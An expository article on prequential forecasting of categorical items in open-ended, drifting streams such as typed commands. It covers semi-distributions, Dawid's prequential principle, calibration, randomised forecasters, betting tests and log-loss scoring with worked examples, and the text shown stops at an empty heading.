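# Online prequential prediction of categorical items in an unbounded, changing stream

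## The task of predicting, observing and updating

Online prequential prediction means forecasting a sequence one step at a time, using only the outcomes so far. In the categorical case, the outcomes are discrete items such as words, typed commands, purchases or file accesses. Before each item arrives, a predictor assigns probabilities to what may come next. After the item arrives, the predictor updates. The predictor can be any rule or system, from a paper tally to a neural network. The stream has no planned end, new items keep appearing, and familiar ones become more or less common or disappear. Statisticians, information theorists and computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem, which also raises an old philosophical question about induction, namely how far past frequencies can guide expectations about the next case.

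The word "prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential", and the statistician Philip Dawid has been writing about the idea since 1984. In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, he describes a process that repeats in rounds. At step t, the predictor has the items from steps 1 to t − 1 and outputs a forecast for item t. Item t then arrives, and the predictor updates any record it keeps before moving on to step t + 1. Under the heading "no peeping", Dawid requires the forecast to be made before anyone observes the value, because its success would otherwise prove nothing.

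Omid Madani gives the most explicit account of this loop for open-ended, changing streams. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (Madani, 2024) calls it the predict-observe-update cycle, with exactly one item per step. *Lifelong Open-Ended Probability Predictors* (Madani, 2026) also assumes that the predictor does not receive the set of items beforehand and that the set may grow without bound.

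### Unordered items, and no list of them

An item is one of the categories that can occur, for instance the Unix command ls, which lists the files in a directory. Items arrive in order of time, but the categories themselves have no order. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called this sort of classification a nominal scale. Numbers on a nominal scale serve only as labels, like the numbers on football shirts, so a statistic is appropriate only if it still holds after the categories are relabelled. Relabelling doesn't affect the counts or the most common category, but it can change which category the mean corresponds to. If ls is coded as 1, cd as 2 and vi as 3, the mean of one ls and one vi is 2, the code for cd. If cd is recoded as 7, the mean is still 2, but no command has that code.

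Interpolation fails for the same reason. Someone who has recorded days of 21 and 23 degrees has some reason to expect a day of 22, even if none has occurred yet, but a record of the commands ls and vi gives no such reason to expect any particular third command. A wrong prediction also can't be close to right. *Predicting Sequences of User Actions* (Davison and Hirsh, 1998) includes part of one user's command log, in which the slip "emasc" comes just before "emacs", the name of a text editor. A human reader can see the resemblance, but a predictor that treats commands as bare categories counts "emasc" as equally different from every other command.

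A predictor can average an item's occurrences. If each step is recorded as 1 when the item occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the mean of these values is the item's relative frequency. Madani therefore treats each observation as a very long row of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the item that occurred, and builds predictors that keep running averages of these rows.

The item set is also open-ended. Any finite string of characters might be a command, and there are infinitely many such strings, so nobody can list the possible items in advance. Much of forecasting theory assumes a finite set instead. Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025), in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*, have their forecaster choose a distribution over a finite alphabet in every round, and the book *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) covers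 only sequences with finitely many possible values. With a known list of k items, a forecaster can start by giving each one probability 1/k and then update on the evidence. Infinitely many items can't all start with the same probability, because the total would exceed 1 if that probability were positive and would be 0 if it were zero.

New items are common enough in practice to matter. Davison and Hirsh collected more than 168,000 commands from 77 users over two to six months, ignoring the commands' arguments. The average user typed more than 2,000 commands but only 77 different ones. New commands made up 8.4% of a user's history on average, and 3.6% of all users' commands pooled together. The average over users is higher because short histories contain a larger share of first occurrences and count as much as long ones.

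Whether a stream is open-ended can depend on what counts as an item. A text can be treated as a sequence of characters from a fixed list, or as a sequence of words from a list to which new words can always be added. *INTENT* (2026), which tests models that predict a bank customer's next transaction, makes the same point about payments, since new merchants open continually while merchant category codes rarely change.

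### Forecasts that leave something over

A forecast cannot include every item in an open-ended set, so Madani allows the forecast Q to be a semi-distribution. Q gives each item i a number Q(i) between 0 and 1. Only finitely many items receive a positive number, and the numbers sum to at most 1. If the sum is exactly 1, Q is an ordinary probability distribution. If it is strictly between 0 and 1, Madani calls Q a strict semi-distribution. Q may also be empty, with 0 for every item, which is a reasonable forecast before any item has been observed.

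In Madani's illustration, a predictor that has received seven letters assigns probabilities of 0.55 to A and 0.2 to B, leaving 0.25 for everything else. This remainder covers slightly more than the new-item probability, which is the probability that the next item has never occurred before. Madani's predictors have limited memory and periodically drop the items with the smallest probabilities, so the remainder also covers old items that have become too rare to track.

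### Ten typed commands

Suppose a user types the commands ls, cd, ls, vi, ls, cd, make, ls, git, vi. The simplest predictor gives each item a probability at step t equal to its relative frequency, which is the number of times it occurred before step t divided by t − 1. At step 1 no items have been observed, so the forecast is empty.

| Step | Forecast before the step | Command that arrives | Probability it had |
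|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | ls | 0 |
| 2 | ls 1 | cd | 0 |
| 3 | ls 0.5, cd 0.5 | ls | 0.5 |
| 4 | ls 0.67, cd 0.33 | vi | 0 |
| 5 | ls 0.5, cd 0.25, vi 0.25 | ls | 0.5 |
| 6 | ls 0.6, cd 0.2, vi 0.2 | cd | 0.2 |
| 7 | ls 0.5, cd 0.33, vi 0.17 | make | 0 |
| 8 | ls 0.43, cd 0.29, vi 0.14, make 0.14 | ls | 0.43 |
| 9 | ls 0.5, cd 0.25, vi 0.125, make 0.125 | git | 0 |
| 10 | ls 0.44, cd 0.22, vi 0.11, make 0.11, git 0.11 | vi | 0.11 |

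Before step 5 the predictor has received two ls, one cd and one vi, so it forecasts ls with probability 0.5 and cd and vi with 0.25 each. This looks sensible, and the next command is ls. Before step 7 the forecast is ls 0.5, cd 0.33 and vi 0.17, which adds up to 1 and leaves no probability for any other command. The next command is make, which had probability 0. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the item that occurred, so the loss at this step is infinite. Relative frequencies give probability 0 to every item on its first appearance, so this happens with all five distinct commands in the table.

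Shrinking each probability by a tenth before step 7 would give ls 0.45, cd 0.30 and vi 0.15, a strict semi-distribution with 0.10 in reserve. But nothing so far justifies choosing a tenth over a hundredth or a third, and the reserve does not distinguish make from the infinitely many other strings the user might have typed. The first of the subject's two difficulties is deciding how much probability to reserve and on what grounds.

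The other is that frequencies change. Two of the first six commands are cd, and none of the last four are. The user may have finished moving between directories and started building a program, in which case a forecast for the eleventh command should give cd a very low probability. But the gap could also be chance. If cd still had a probability of one third at every step, independently of the others, four commands in a row would lack it about one time in five. Relative frequency would give cd 0.2 at step 11 in either case, because cd has appeared twice in ten commands. Reacting to every such gap would make a predictor erratic, but if it never reacted, it would keep forecasting commands the user had stopped using long ago. Madani describes this as a form of the dilemma between stability and plasticity.

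Each of the two difficulties also makes the other harder, because a typing error looks the same on first appearance as the start of a new habit. Madani's predictors target only salient items, those whose current probability reaches a threshold such as 0.01, and must learn these quickly while ignoring one-off items.

Madani models the stream as a series of stable periods. Within each period, every item is drawn independently from one fixed semi-distribution, and any draw from the unallocated probability produces a rare item. The semi-distribution changes between periods. In one example, item A vanishes at step 700, two new items appear, W becomes more probable and B stays as it was. Ideally, a predictor would change its probabilities for the affected items and leave B's alone. The model assumes that each period lasts long enough for learning and that no adversary knows how the predictor works.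 Such an adversary could wait until an item received a positive probability and then stop producing it, making every forecast useless. Madani acknowledges that real streams depart from this model in several ways, and therefore tests the methods on real data.

### Neighbouring problems

Most work in machine learning trains a model on one set of data and tests it on another. With the ten commands, this might mean computing frequencies from the first five (ls 0.6, cd 0.2, vi 0.2) and scoring them as a fixed forecast on the last five. Both make and git would get a probability of 0, however often the user typed them. Davison and Hirsh rejected such a split because their method was meant to adapt. They tested on every command in turn, training on the preceding ones, which also yields the largest number of tests on unseen data and resembles how people would use such a system. Cross-validation, where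 each part of the data takes a turn as the test set for a model trained on the rest, would be worse here, because later commands would help to forecast earlier ones. The tutorial abstract *Prequential Analysis* distinguishes one-step-ahead forecasting by the fact that no two observations can each contribute to the other's forecast.

In Dawid's older example, from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a weather forecaster each day forecasts the next day's weather using everything known up to that point. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) measured what a frozen model would miss by comparing the daily distribution of items on an industrial recommendation platform with that of the first day. The divergence rose without levelling off. Chance variation would make any two days differ somewhat, but it would not make the gap widen over time. This is one platform, and others may drift more slowly.

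Estimating a single fixed distribution is a different and easier problem, because every observation is equally informative however old it is, and more data always helps. Mazzetto (2024) explains in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* that when the distribution changes and each time step provides only one sample, using more samples means using older ones, which come from a distribution that no longer holds. Convergence in the limit is much less appealing under these conditions. Madani prefers a method that gets near the right probability after 10 observations of an item to one that needs 100 but ends up more precise, and for many purposes accepts an estimate within a factor of two.

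Forecasting a numerical time series follows the same loop of predicting, observing and updating, but the outcomes are numbers instead of categories. In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk list the forms a forecast can take when the outcome is a number such as tomorrow's maximum temperature: an expected value, an expected value with a variance, an interval that should contain the outcome at odds of 99 to 1, or a whole probability distribution. Only the last applies to commands. A distribution over temperatures can be a smooth curve that covers values nobody has recorded, because nearby values have occurred. Commands have no nearby values, so a distribution over them cannot extend to unseen commands in this way. Dawid and Vovk's other example, rain or no rain, is categorical, but it only ever has two possible outcomes.

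### Where the task arises

Text compression is the oldest of the practical settings. An adaptive compressor gives short codes to symbols that its predictor rates as probable, so better forecasts mean smaller files. The program that unpacks the file has to reproduce the same forecasts from only the symbols already decoded, so the "no peeping" rule is a technical necessity. Compression methods also work on other streams. In *Predicting file-system actions from prior events*, Kroeger and Long (1996) applied Prediction by Partial Match, a compression method that uses the preceding symbols as context, to the sequence of files that a computer opens. In simulation, loading the likely next files ahead of time gave on average 15% more cache hits than the usual policy of keeping whatever was used most recently.

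Command prediction, the setting of Davison and Hirsh, supports interfaces that adapt to one person's habits. Recommender systems perform the same task at a larger scale. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) describes a round in which the system gives its top few suggestions for the active user, then trains on the item the user chose. *A Survey on Incremental Update for Neural Recommender Systems* (2023) calls this test-then-learn and contrasts it with the one-time evaluation of systems trained in batches. A ranked list is less informative than a set of probabilities because it does not show how much more likely one item is than another, or how likely the user is to choose something outside the list.

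Madani's motivation is a system that changes its own stream. In Prediction Games, a program reads lines of text. Its first concepts are single characters, from which it gradually builds larger ones, such as words. Each concept predicts the concepts that occur near it and is also an item for others to predict. When the program starts using a new concept, all the existing predictors receive a new item, even if the text itself has not changed. Madani earlier handled this by periodically copying the concepts and relearning everything from scratch, which was slow and changed the system's behaviour abruptly.

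In all of these settings, the basic protocol assumes that the item becomes known after every forecast, whatever the forecast was, and before the next one is due. A command shell meets this condition almost perfectly, since it records what the user typed whether or not anything predicted it. Recommendation meets it less well, because showing someone a product may cause them to pick it. When outcomes arrive late, as with a loan that may default a year later, a predictor must make many more forecasts before it can learn from the first.

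## Judging a predictor only by its forecasts and the outcomes

A thousand steps of the loop produce a thousand one-step-ahead forecasts, each followed by the item that arrived. *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) introduced an approach that grades a predictor only by comparing such forecasts with what happened. Any method of inference can act as a predictor, whatever theory lies behind it. The grade does not depend on the predictor's code, whether its assumptions about the stream are true, or how it would have done on other streams.

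### The weak and strong prequential principles

Dawid and Vovk later split the prequential principle into two versions. Under the weak prequential principle, a test of whether forecasts agree with outcomes may use only the forecasts the predictor issued and the outcomes that occurred. Some natural tests violate this principle, even though it can seem obvious.

A predictor for coin tosses might start by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. Before the first toss, its probability of heads is one half for every toss. After r heads in n tosses, its forecast for the next toss is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the forecasts settle near 0.8, which is as good as anyone could reasonably ask. A test that compared the share of heads with the initial one half would still fail the predictor, because of probabilities it had revised long before it forecast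 toss 50. The record of forecasts and outcomes doesn't include the initial probabilities for later tosses, and a predictor with different ones could have issued the same forecasts.

A test that respects the weak principle produces a number measuring the discrepancy between forecasts and outcomes. Someone still has to decide whether that number is too large, usually by asking how often so large a discrepancy would arise if the forecasts were right. The answer may depend on the predictor's whole joint distribution, meaning the probabilities it would give to every possible sequence of outcomes, but the record contains only the forecasts made along the sequence that occurred. The strong prequential principle requires the answer to be the same whatever the joint distribution is, as long as the forecasts and outcomes both follow it, at least when there is plenty of data.

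Dawid and Vovk construct a test that fails this requirement. Two predictors forecast a series of numbers, all of which turn out to be 4. One predicts that each number will be about half the previous one, and the other predicts independent numbers around 2. They give the same forecast for the first number, and after each 4 both give the same bell curve centred on 2. The test measures how surprising a final value of 4 would have been under each predictor at the start of the series. The significance level is 0.00027 for the first predictor and 0.023 for the second, although their forecasts and outcomes are identical. The difference comes entirely from what each would have forecast on sequences that did not occur.

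### Why only the realised record counts

One reason to judge a predictor only by its forecasts and the outcomes is that nobody knows the probabilities that govern what a user will type next, and there may not be any. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid denies that a data-generating process exists: "I think there's just data." On that view, it makes no sense to grade a forecast by its distance from the true probability.

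The argument also holds for people who believe in true probabilities, because data can't determine them. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, counts a model as refuted only if something happens that had probability 0 under it. By that standard, even an infinite sequence of tosses couldn't distinguish a fair coin from one whose probability of heads on toss i is 0.5 + 0.4/i, which is 0.9 on the first toss, 0.7 on the second, and gets ever closer to 0.5. This hardly matters for prediction, because forecasts from the two models become indistinguishable, but it means that passing every test doesn't show that a model is the true one.

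The next premise is that no outcome has tested a forecast the predictor never issued. In the ten-command example, the predictor would have made some forecast for step 4 if the third command had been git instead of ls. No command tested that forecast, so it can't count for or against the predictor.

If we also assume that judging by results means comparing forecasts with outcomes, a predictor's grade can depend only on its recorded forecasts and their outcomes. Two predictors with the same record must then get the same grade, even if one is a careful model and the other made lucky guesses. This conclusion depends mostly on that last assumption. Someone who finds a bug in a predictor's code has a reason to distrust it that isn't in the record, and the principle doesn't cover such reasons.

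A predictor's forecasts and their outcomes reveal little about its quality until the record is long. Davis (2014), in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, considers the claim that next week's return on a stock index has a particular distribution. The observed return refutes the claim only if it lies outside the range that the distribution allowed. Davis says this never happens in practice, because financial models allow any return. In an open-ended stream, a predictor that uses plain relative frequencies is refuted in this way whenever a new item appears, because it gave that item probability 0. If a forecast leaves some probability for unexpected items, the assessor has to pool many steps to judge the predictor.

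### Calibration

The most familiar way of pooling is to check calibration. Of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, about 30% should be wet, and likewise for every other forecast probability. The days can differ in every other way, including season and preceding weather, and the check doesn't assume that each had a "true" 30% chance of rain.

If the forecasts are right, the expected number of wet days in 100 such days is 30. Each day contributes a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the total has a standard deviation of √21, about 4.6. A count of 33 would be unremarkable, but 45 is 3.3 standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. Dawid uses this test to illustrate the strong principle because the comparison with the normal curve holds for almost any joint distribution behind the forecasts. Wet days may come in runs, for example,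 and the assessor can apply the test without knowing how.

One forecaster in Chicago issued 2,820 twelve-hour rain forecasts between 1972 and 1976. Davis reproduces the plot of the observed frequency of rain against the forecast probability, and judges the forecaster well calibrated. The same check works for a stream of items if the assessor takes one event at a time. For example, ls should occur at about half of the steps where the predictor gave it a probability near 0.5, and a new item should occur at about a tenth of the steps where the predictor gave that event a probability near 0.1.

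Calibration alone is a weak requirement. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* points out that a forecaster who gave the long-term frequency of rain every day would be well calibrated and nearly useless. A forecast of 0.5 for every toss would also be well calibrated if heads and tails strictly alternated. To catch such cases, Dawid lets the assessor choose a subset of steps and compare the average forecast with the average outcome there. The assessor may select a step using only what is known before its outcome, including the forecast itself. One of Dawid's examples selects the third day after two rainy days if the forecast is below 0.5. For the command stream, a useful subset would be the steps where cd has not appeared in the previous 20. This subset would reveal a predictor that still gave cd a probability of 0.2 long after the user had stopped using it, even if the predictor's overall average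 looked fine.

The strictest version, computable calibration, requires agreement on every infinite subset that a computer program could select in this way. Dawid showed that if two computable predictors both pass on the same sequence, their forecasts on it must converge to each other. The probabilities are then objective in a sense, without anyone assuming a true law, although they still depend on the information the predictors receive. No computable procedure finds these probabilities in general, and for some sequences no predictor passes.

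### What a coherent Bayesian expects

A coherent Bayesian holds a joint distribution over everything that might happen and forecasts by conditioning it on what has happened so far. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* proves that such a forecaster gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run, on any subset of forecasts for which an assessor selects each one before seeing its outcome.

The core of the proof uses each day's error, which is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each error has an expected value of 0 given everything known beforehand, so the errors are uncorrelated. Each also has a variance of at most 1/4. The average of n errors therefore has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which shrinks to 0 as n grows. The full theorem gives the stronger result that the average error converges to 0 with probability 1.

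Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) conclude in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that an assessor who knows all the previous outcomes always expects to be calibrated, but one without that feedback expects this only under a further condition.

Dawid saw the theorem as a problem for coherence. Suppose that over many years it has rained on 45% of the days when a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. It would be sensible to start saying 45% instead. But the forecaster already knew that record when saying 30% this morning, so changing the figure to 45% would mean holding two probabilities for the same event on the same information. A coherent forecaster has to attribute the mismatch to chance, however long it has lasted. Few real forecasters trust themselves that much, and their records suggest that such trust would be misplaced.

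### An outcome rule that defeats every deterministic predictor

A forecaster who is certain of being calibrated may still be miscalibrated on the actual stream. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no such forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence. In Oakes's construction, the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. If the forecast x is at most 0.5, the chance of rain is x + 0.5. If x is above 0.5, the chance is 1 − x. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and on 10% of the days with a forecast of 0.9.

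In a comment on Oakes the same year, Dawid used an even simpler, deterministic rule: the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5. If a predictor alternated between 0.4 and 0.6, the outcomes would alternate between 1 and 0. Comparing only the overall averages would miss the failure, since the forecasts and the outcomes both average 0.5. Grouping the outcomes by forecast reveals it, because the outcome is always 1 when the forecast is 0.4 and always 0 when it is 0.6.

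A deterministic predictor always issues the same forecast after the same history, so anyone with a copy can compute in advance, one outcome at a time, the sequence that defeats it. Every deterministic predictor has such a sequence, however well designed it is, so none can be guaranteed to do well on every stream. But this is no reason to expect ordinary streams to behave this way, since a user typing commands seldom knows or cares what a program predicted.

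### What randomised forecasts can achieve

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a way around the impossibility in 1998. Their predictor chooses its forecast partly at random. Whoever sets the outcome may know the whole history and the probabilities of the possible forecasts, but must fix the outcome before the random draw. Dawid's rule then no longer works, because applying it requires knowing which side of 0.5 the forecast will fall on. Foster and Vohra proved that a suitable randomised predictor comes as close to calibration as one likes in the long run, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

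A simple predictor of this kind uses only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and keeps a tally for each. The tally is the number of wet days on which the predictor used that forecast, minus the number that the forecast implied. At 0 the tally can't be negative, and at 1 it can't be positive. If some forecast has a tally of exactly 0, the predictor uses it. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring forecasts, say 0.4 and 0.5, with a positive tally at the lower one and a negative tally at the higher one. The predictor picks one of them at random, with chances inversely proportional to the sizes of their tallies.

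For example, if the tally is +6 at 0.4 and −3 at 0.5, the predictor forecasts 0.4 with probability one third and 0.5 with probability two thirds. Rain would move the tally away from zero if the forecast was 0.4 and towards zero if it was 0.5, and a dry day would do the opposite. In expectation, the effects on the squared tallies nearly cancel in both cases, so whoever sets the outcome can't do much damage. The remaining damage depends on the gap between neighbouring forecasts, and a finer grid reduces it.

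This predictor uses no information about weather, only its own past errors, yet it ends up calibrated, so calibration can't be proof of knowledge. Davis found something similar with real data, where a simple feedback algorithm forecast weekly risk levels for the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, and easily passed tests for calibration and independence. To detect ignorance, an assessor needs a further test, such as comparing the total log loss of two predictors on the same stream.

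The guarantee that randomising gives also depends on the outcome preceding the draw. It no longer holds if people see the drawn forecast and then act on it, as the users of a recommender system do.

### Betting against the forecasts

Another way to test forecasts is to treat them as prices. If the forecast for rain is 0.3, a sceptic may buy or sell any number of tickets at £0.30 each, and each ticket pays £1 if it rains. The sceptic starts with £1, bets before each outcome and must never risk going into debt. If H is the number of tickets bought (negative for tickets sold), p the forecast and x the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), the sceptic's capital changes by H(x − p). Every such bet is fair under the predictor's own probabilities, so a sceptic who grows rich has discredited the forecasts. The mathematician Jean Ville used this idea in 1939, and Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built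 a theory of probability on it in 2001.

The amount the sceptic wins measures the strength of the evidence against the forecasts. If the forecasts are right, the probability that the sceptic's capital ever reaches c pounds is at most 1/c. Reaching £100 is therefore evidence against the predictor at least as strong as a result at the 1% significance level. The bound covers the entire run, so the sceptic can check the balance after every step and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

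With many possible items, the sceptic can bet by making rival forecasts. Each step multiplies the sceptic's capital by q/p, where p is the predictor's probability for the item that arrives and q is the sceptic's. Suppose a predictor keeps giving cd a probability of 0.2 after the user has abandoned it. The sceptic gives cd 0.02 and scales up the other probabilities in proportion, so that their total rises from 0.8 to 0.98. Each step without cd then multiplies the capital by 0.98/0.8, or 1.225, and £1 becomes about £106 after 23 steps. A single cd would cut the capital to a tenth, so the sceptic loses heavily if they mistake a chance gap for a change.

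Forecasts of zero do worst. Before step 7 of the ten-command example, a ticket on "anything except ls, cd and vi" would have cost nothing, so the sceptic could have taken a million tickets and collected £1 million when the command make arrived.

Betting also shows the failure under Dawid's outcome rule. A sceptic with K pounds buys K tickets whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and sells K tickets otherwise. The sceptic's capital grows by at least half every day and passes £100 within 12 days.

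In Dawid's view, the betting test is in some sense the strongest available, because forecasts that survive it also pass tests such as computable calibration. It doesn't require anyone to assume a probability law for the stream. Vovk proved in 2009 that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the test agrees with the conventional theory. The betting test measures how improbable a disagreement between forecasts and outcomes is by the least capital a sceptic needs to be sure of reaching £1 if it happens. For any reasonably well-defined disagreement, this amount equals the highest probability of the disagreement under any joint distribution the forecaster might be using.

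### Objections and replies

The principle ignores how a predictor arrived at its forecasts, which many people find hard to accept. A sound model and a run of lucky guesses get equal credit if their forecasts coincide. One reply is that lucky guesses are very unlikely to keep matching a good model for thousands of steps. Dawid would add that if a model's soundness affects results at all, it does so through the forecasts the model issues.

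The reply is less convincing when conditions are about to change. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) examines conformal prediction, a method for turning any model's output into sets that contain the right answer with a guaranteed frequency. In one of the paper's examples, a team calibrates such sets on one mix of cases and then uses them on another. Each kind of case behaves exactly as before, but the sets can now be too large or too small because the calibration averaged over the old mix. This criticism concerns sets, not full probability forecasts, but a similar problem can arise with forecasts in a changing stream. A predictor's good record depends on the conditions in which it was tested, and knowing how the predictor works may help in guessing what it will do under new ones.

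Even if we judge a predictor only by its forecasts and the outcomes, as Dawid proposes, it matters whether the forecasts were made before the outcomes were known. A list of probabilities can't show this, so only a trustworthy procedure can establish it. Someone who tries fifty settings on a recorded stream and reports the best has also used the outcomes, though less blatantly.

Another objection is that a predictor that learns as it goes will issue different forecasts, and may get a different grade, if the same items arrive in a different order. In a real stream, the order is part of what happened, and shuffling the items would erase the changes that a good predictor should track, so this is not a defect. The objection is stronger for unordered records, because somebody has to choose an order. Dawid replies that the choice is "asymptotically unimportant", but it can still matter with only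 50 records.

For some predictors the problem disappears under log loss. A probability assignment is exchangeable if reordering the items in a sequence doesn't change the sequence's probability. The coin predictor with the forecast (r + 1)/(n + 2) is an example. It gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails, heads, heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, also 1/12. Total log loss depends only on this product, so it is the same for every order.

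Speaking to Vovk and Shafer in 2022, Dawid called the prequential principle "a rather vague principle" and "a meta-principle more than a principle", and doubted that it had influenced anyone's work apart from theirs and perhaps a few others'. It doesn't specify which test to use, and quite different tests comply with it. But it excludes some, such as the coin and bell-curve tests described earlier, and the tests that comply are precise enough to compute. The principle is not vague in the betting framework, because the sceptic has only forecasts and outcomes to work with.

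Dawid also conceded two limits that matter more in practice. His definitive tests need infinitely many observations, and he agreed with Vovk that this is unachievable. Betting helps because it gives a usable number after any finite number of observations. The theory also depends on forecasting one step ahead. Someone who forecasts a week ahead every day issues seven forecasts before learning how the first turned out. A single unexpected storm can spoil all seven, so their errors don't behave like successive bets in a fair game. Dawid called week-ahead prediction an important problem that he didn't know how to handle.

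### Comparison with cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation forecasts each observation from all the others, including later ones. Like the prequential approach, it never uses an observation in its own forecast. Doing so would make any method look better than it is, an effect *Prequential Analysis* calls substitution bias.

Cross-validation still allows an indirect form of the bias, as the ten commands (ls, cd, ls, vi, ls, cd, make, ls, git, vi) show. When the assessor leaves out either cd, the other remains and gives cd a probability of 1/9. Only make and git, which occur once each, get a probability of 0. In the prequential run, all five distinct commands had probability 0 when they first appeared. Leave-one-out would therefore count two zero-probability commands in ten instead of the five that occurred in real time, which is a serious error for a stream where new items keep arriving.

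The difference also affects how far an assessor can trust the average. Dawid describes both kinds of assessment as unbiased but only the prequential kind as uncorrelated, because earlier items help to forecast later ones but never the reverse. This lack of correlation is why simple calculations like the one for the 100 days work. A method also gains nothing by memorising noise, because the noise doesn't help it forecast the next item.

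When the data form a fixed batch, cross-validation has the advantage of estimating how a fully trained method will perform, because each of its forecasts draws on nearly all the observations. A prequential total also includes the poor forecasts made before the predictor had learned much. The abstract of *Prequential Analysis* says the prequential approach gives more reliable results even for data with no natural order, but it describes no experiment to support this. For an endless stream, the early forecasts belong in the total because a predictor that has to keep learning new items will keep making forecasts like them.

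## Scoring probability forecasts by logarithmic loss

Calibration checks and betting can expose a bad predictor, but choosing among several predictors is easier with a single number for each. The usual way to get that number is to assign a loss at every step and add up the losses. Log loss, introduced earlier with the ten commands, is −ln q, where q is the probability the predictor gave to the item that occurred. The loss is 0 when q is 1, 0.69 nats when q is 0.5, 2.30 nats when q is 0.1, and 4.61 nats when q is 0.01. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

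### Proper scoring rules

An apparently simpler loss, 1 minus the probability forecast for the item that occurred, favours overconfident forecasts. Suppose the next command is ls with probability 0.6 and cd with probability 0.4, and a predictor forecasts ls with probability q and cd with probability 1 − q. Its expected loss is 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q, or 0.6 − 0.2q. The correct forecast, q = 0.6, has an expected loss of 0.48, but q = 1 lowers it to 0.40. A program tuned to minimise this loss would therefore assign probability 1 to whichever item is most likely.

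A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". John McCarthy first stated the requirement clearly in 1956.

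Properness only helps if the forecaster wants a low expected loss, which is different from wanting to win. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York. MacKay was leading the first one with a few games left, so he switched to more cautious probabilities than he had calculated to stop anyone from overtaking him. Someone in second place has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate their probabilities and hope for luck.

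### Entropy plus divergence

Let p(i) be the true probability of item i at some step and q(i) the forecast. The expected log loss is −Σ p(i) ln q(i), summed over all items that can occur. Adding and subtracting Σ p(i) ln p(i) splits it into two parts:

−Σ p(i) ln q(i) = −Σ p(i) ln p(i) + Σ p(i) ln [p(i)/q(i)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution. It measures how unpredictable the next item is and does not depend on the forecast. The second term is the KL divergence from the forecast to the truth, which is the extra loss from forecasting q when p is true.

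The KL divergence is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q(i)/p(i) gives

−KL = Σ p(i) ln [q(i)/p(i)] ≤ Σ p(i) [q(i)/p(i) − 1] = Σ q(i) − Σ p(i) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the true probabilities sum to 1 and the forecast probabilities sum to at most 1. Equality requires q(i) = p(i) for every item that can occur, so the true distribution is the unique best forecast and log loss is strictly proper. As Madani points out, the forecast may be a semi-distribution, since its probabilities need only sum to at most 1 for the argument to hold.

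For example, suppose the true probabilities are 0.5 for ls, 0.25 for cd and 0.25 for vi. The entropy is 1.04 nats. A predictor that swaps the probabilities of ls and cd has an expected loss of 1.21 nats, of which 0.17 is KL divergence.

An assessor sees only the loss, not its two parts. An average of 1.2 nats per step might come from a poor predictor on an easy stream or an excellent one on a hard stream, so the assessor can learn little about skill by comparing losses across streams. If two predictors forecast the same stream, the entropy is the same for both and cancels when the assessor subtracts one total from the other, even if the true probabilities change from step to step.

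### Summed loss and the probability of the whole sequence

Suppose a predictor gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three successive items that occurred. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each conditional on the items before it. The predictor therefore gave the whole sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. The three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22 nats, and their sum, 2.30, equals −ln 0.1. In bits, the losses are 1, 2 and 0.32, which add up to 3.32.

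Total log loss over any number of steps is minus the log of the joint probability that the predictor gave to the observed sequence, because the logarithm turns a product into a sum. MacKay notes that only the logarithmic rule gives the same result whether an assessor scores several independent events separately or as one combined event.

The identity also connects log loss to betting. Each step multiplies the sceptic's capital by q/p, so the log of the final capital is the predictor's total log loss minus the sceptic's. The sceptic who turned £1 into £106 by betting against cd had a total loss about 4.7 nats lower than the predictor's.

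If the sceptic knows the true probabilities, the expected growth of the log of their capital is the KL divergence. In MacKay's coin example, a bookmaker offers even odds on a coin that a gambler knows is biased towards heads. If heads has probability 0.6, the best long-run policy, called Kelly betting, is to stake a fifth of current capital on heads at every toss. The log of the gambler's capital then grows by an average of 0.020 per toss, which is the KL divergence between a 60:40 forecast and a 50:50 one.

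### Code length and model selection

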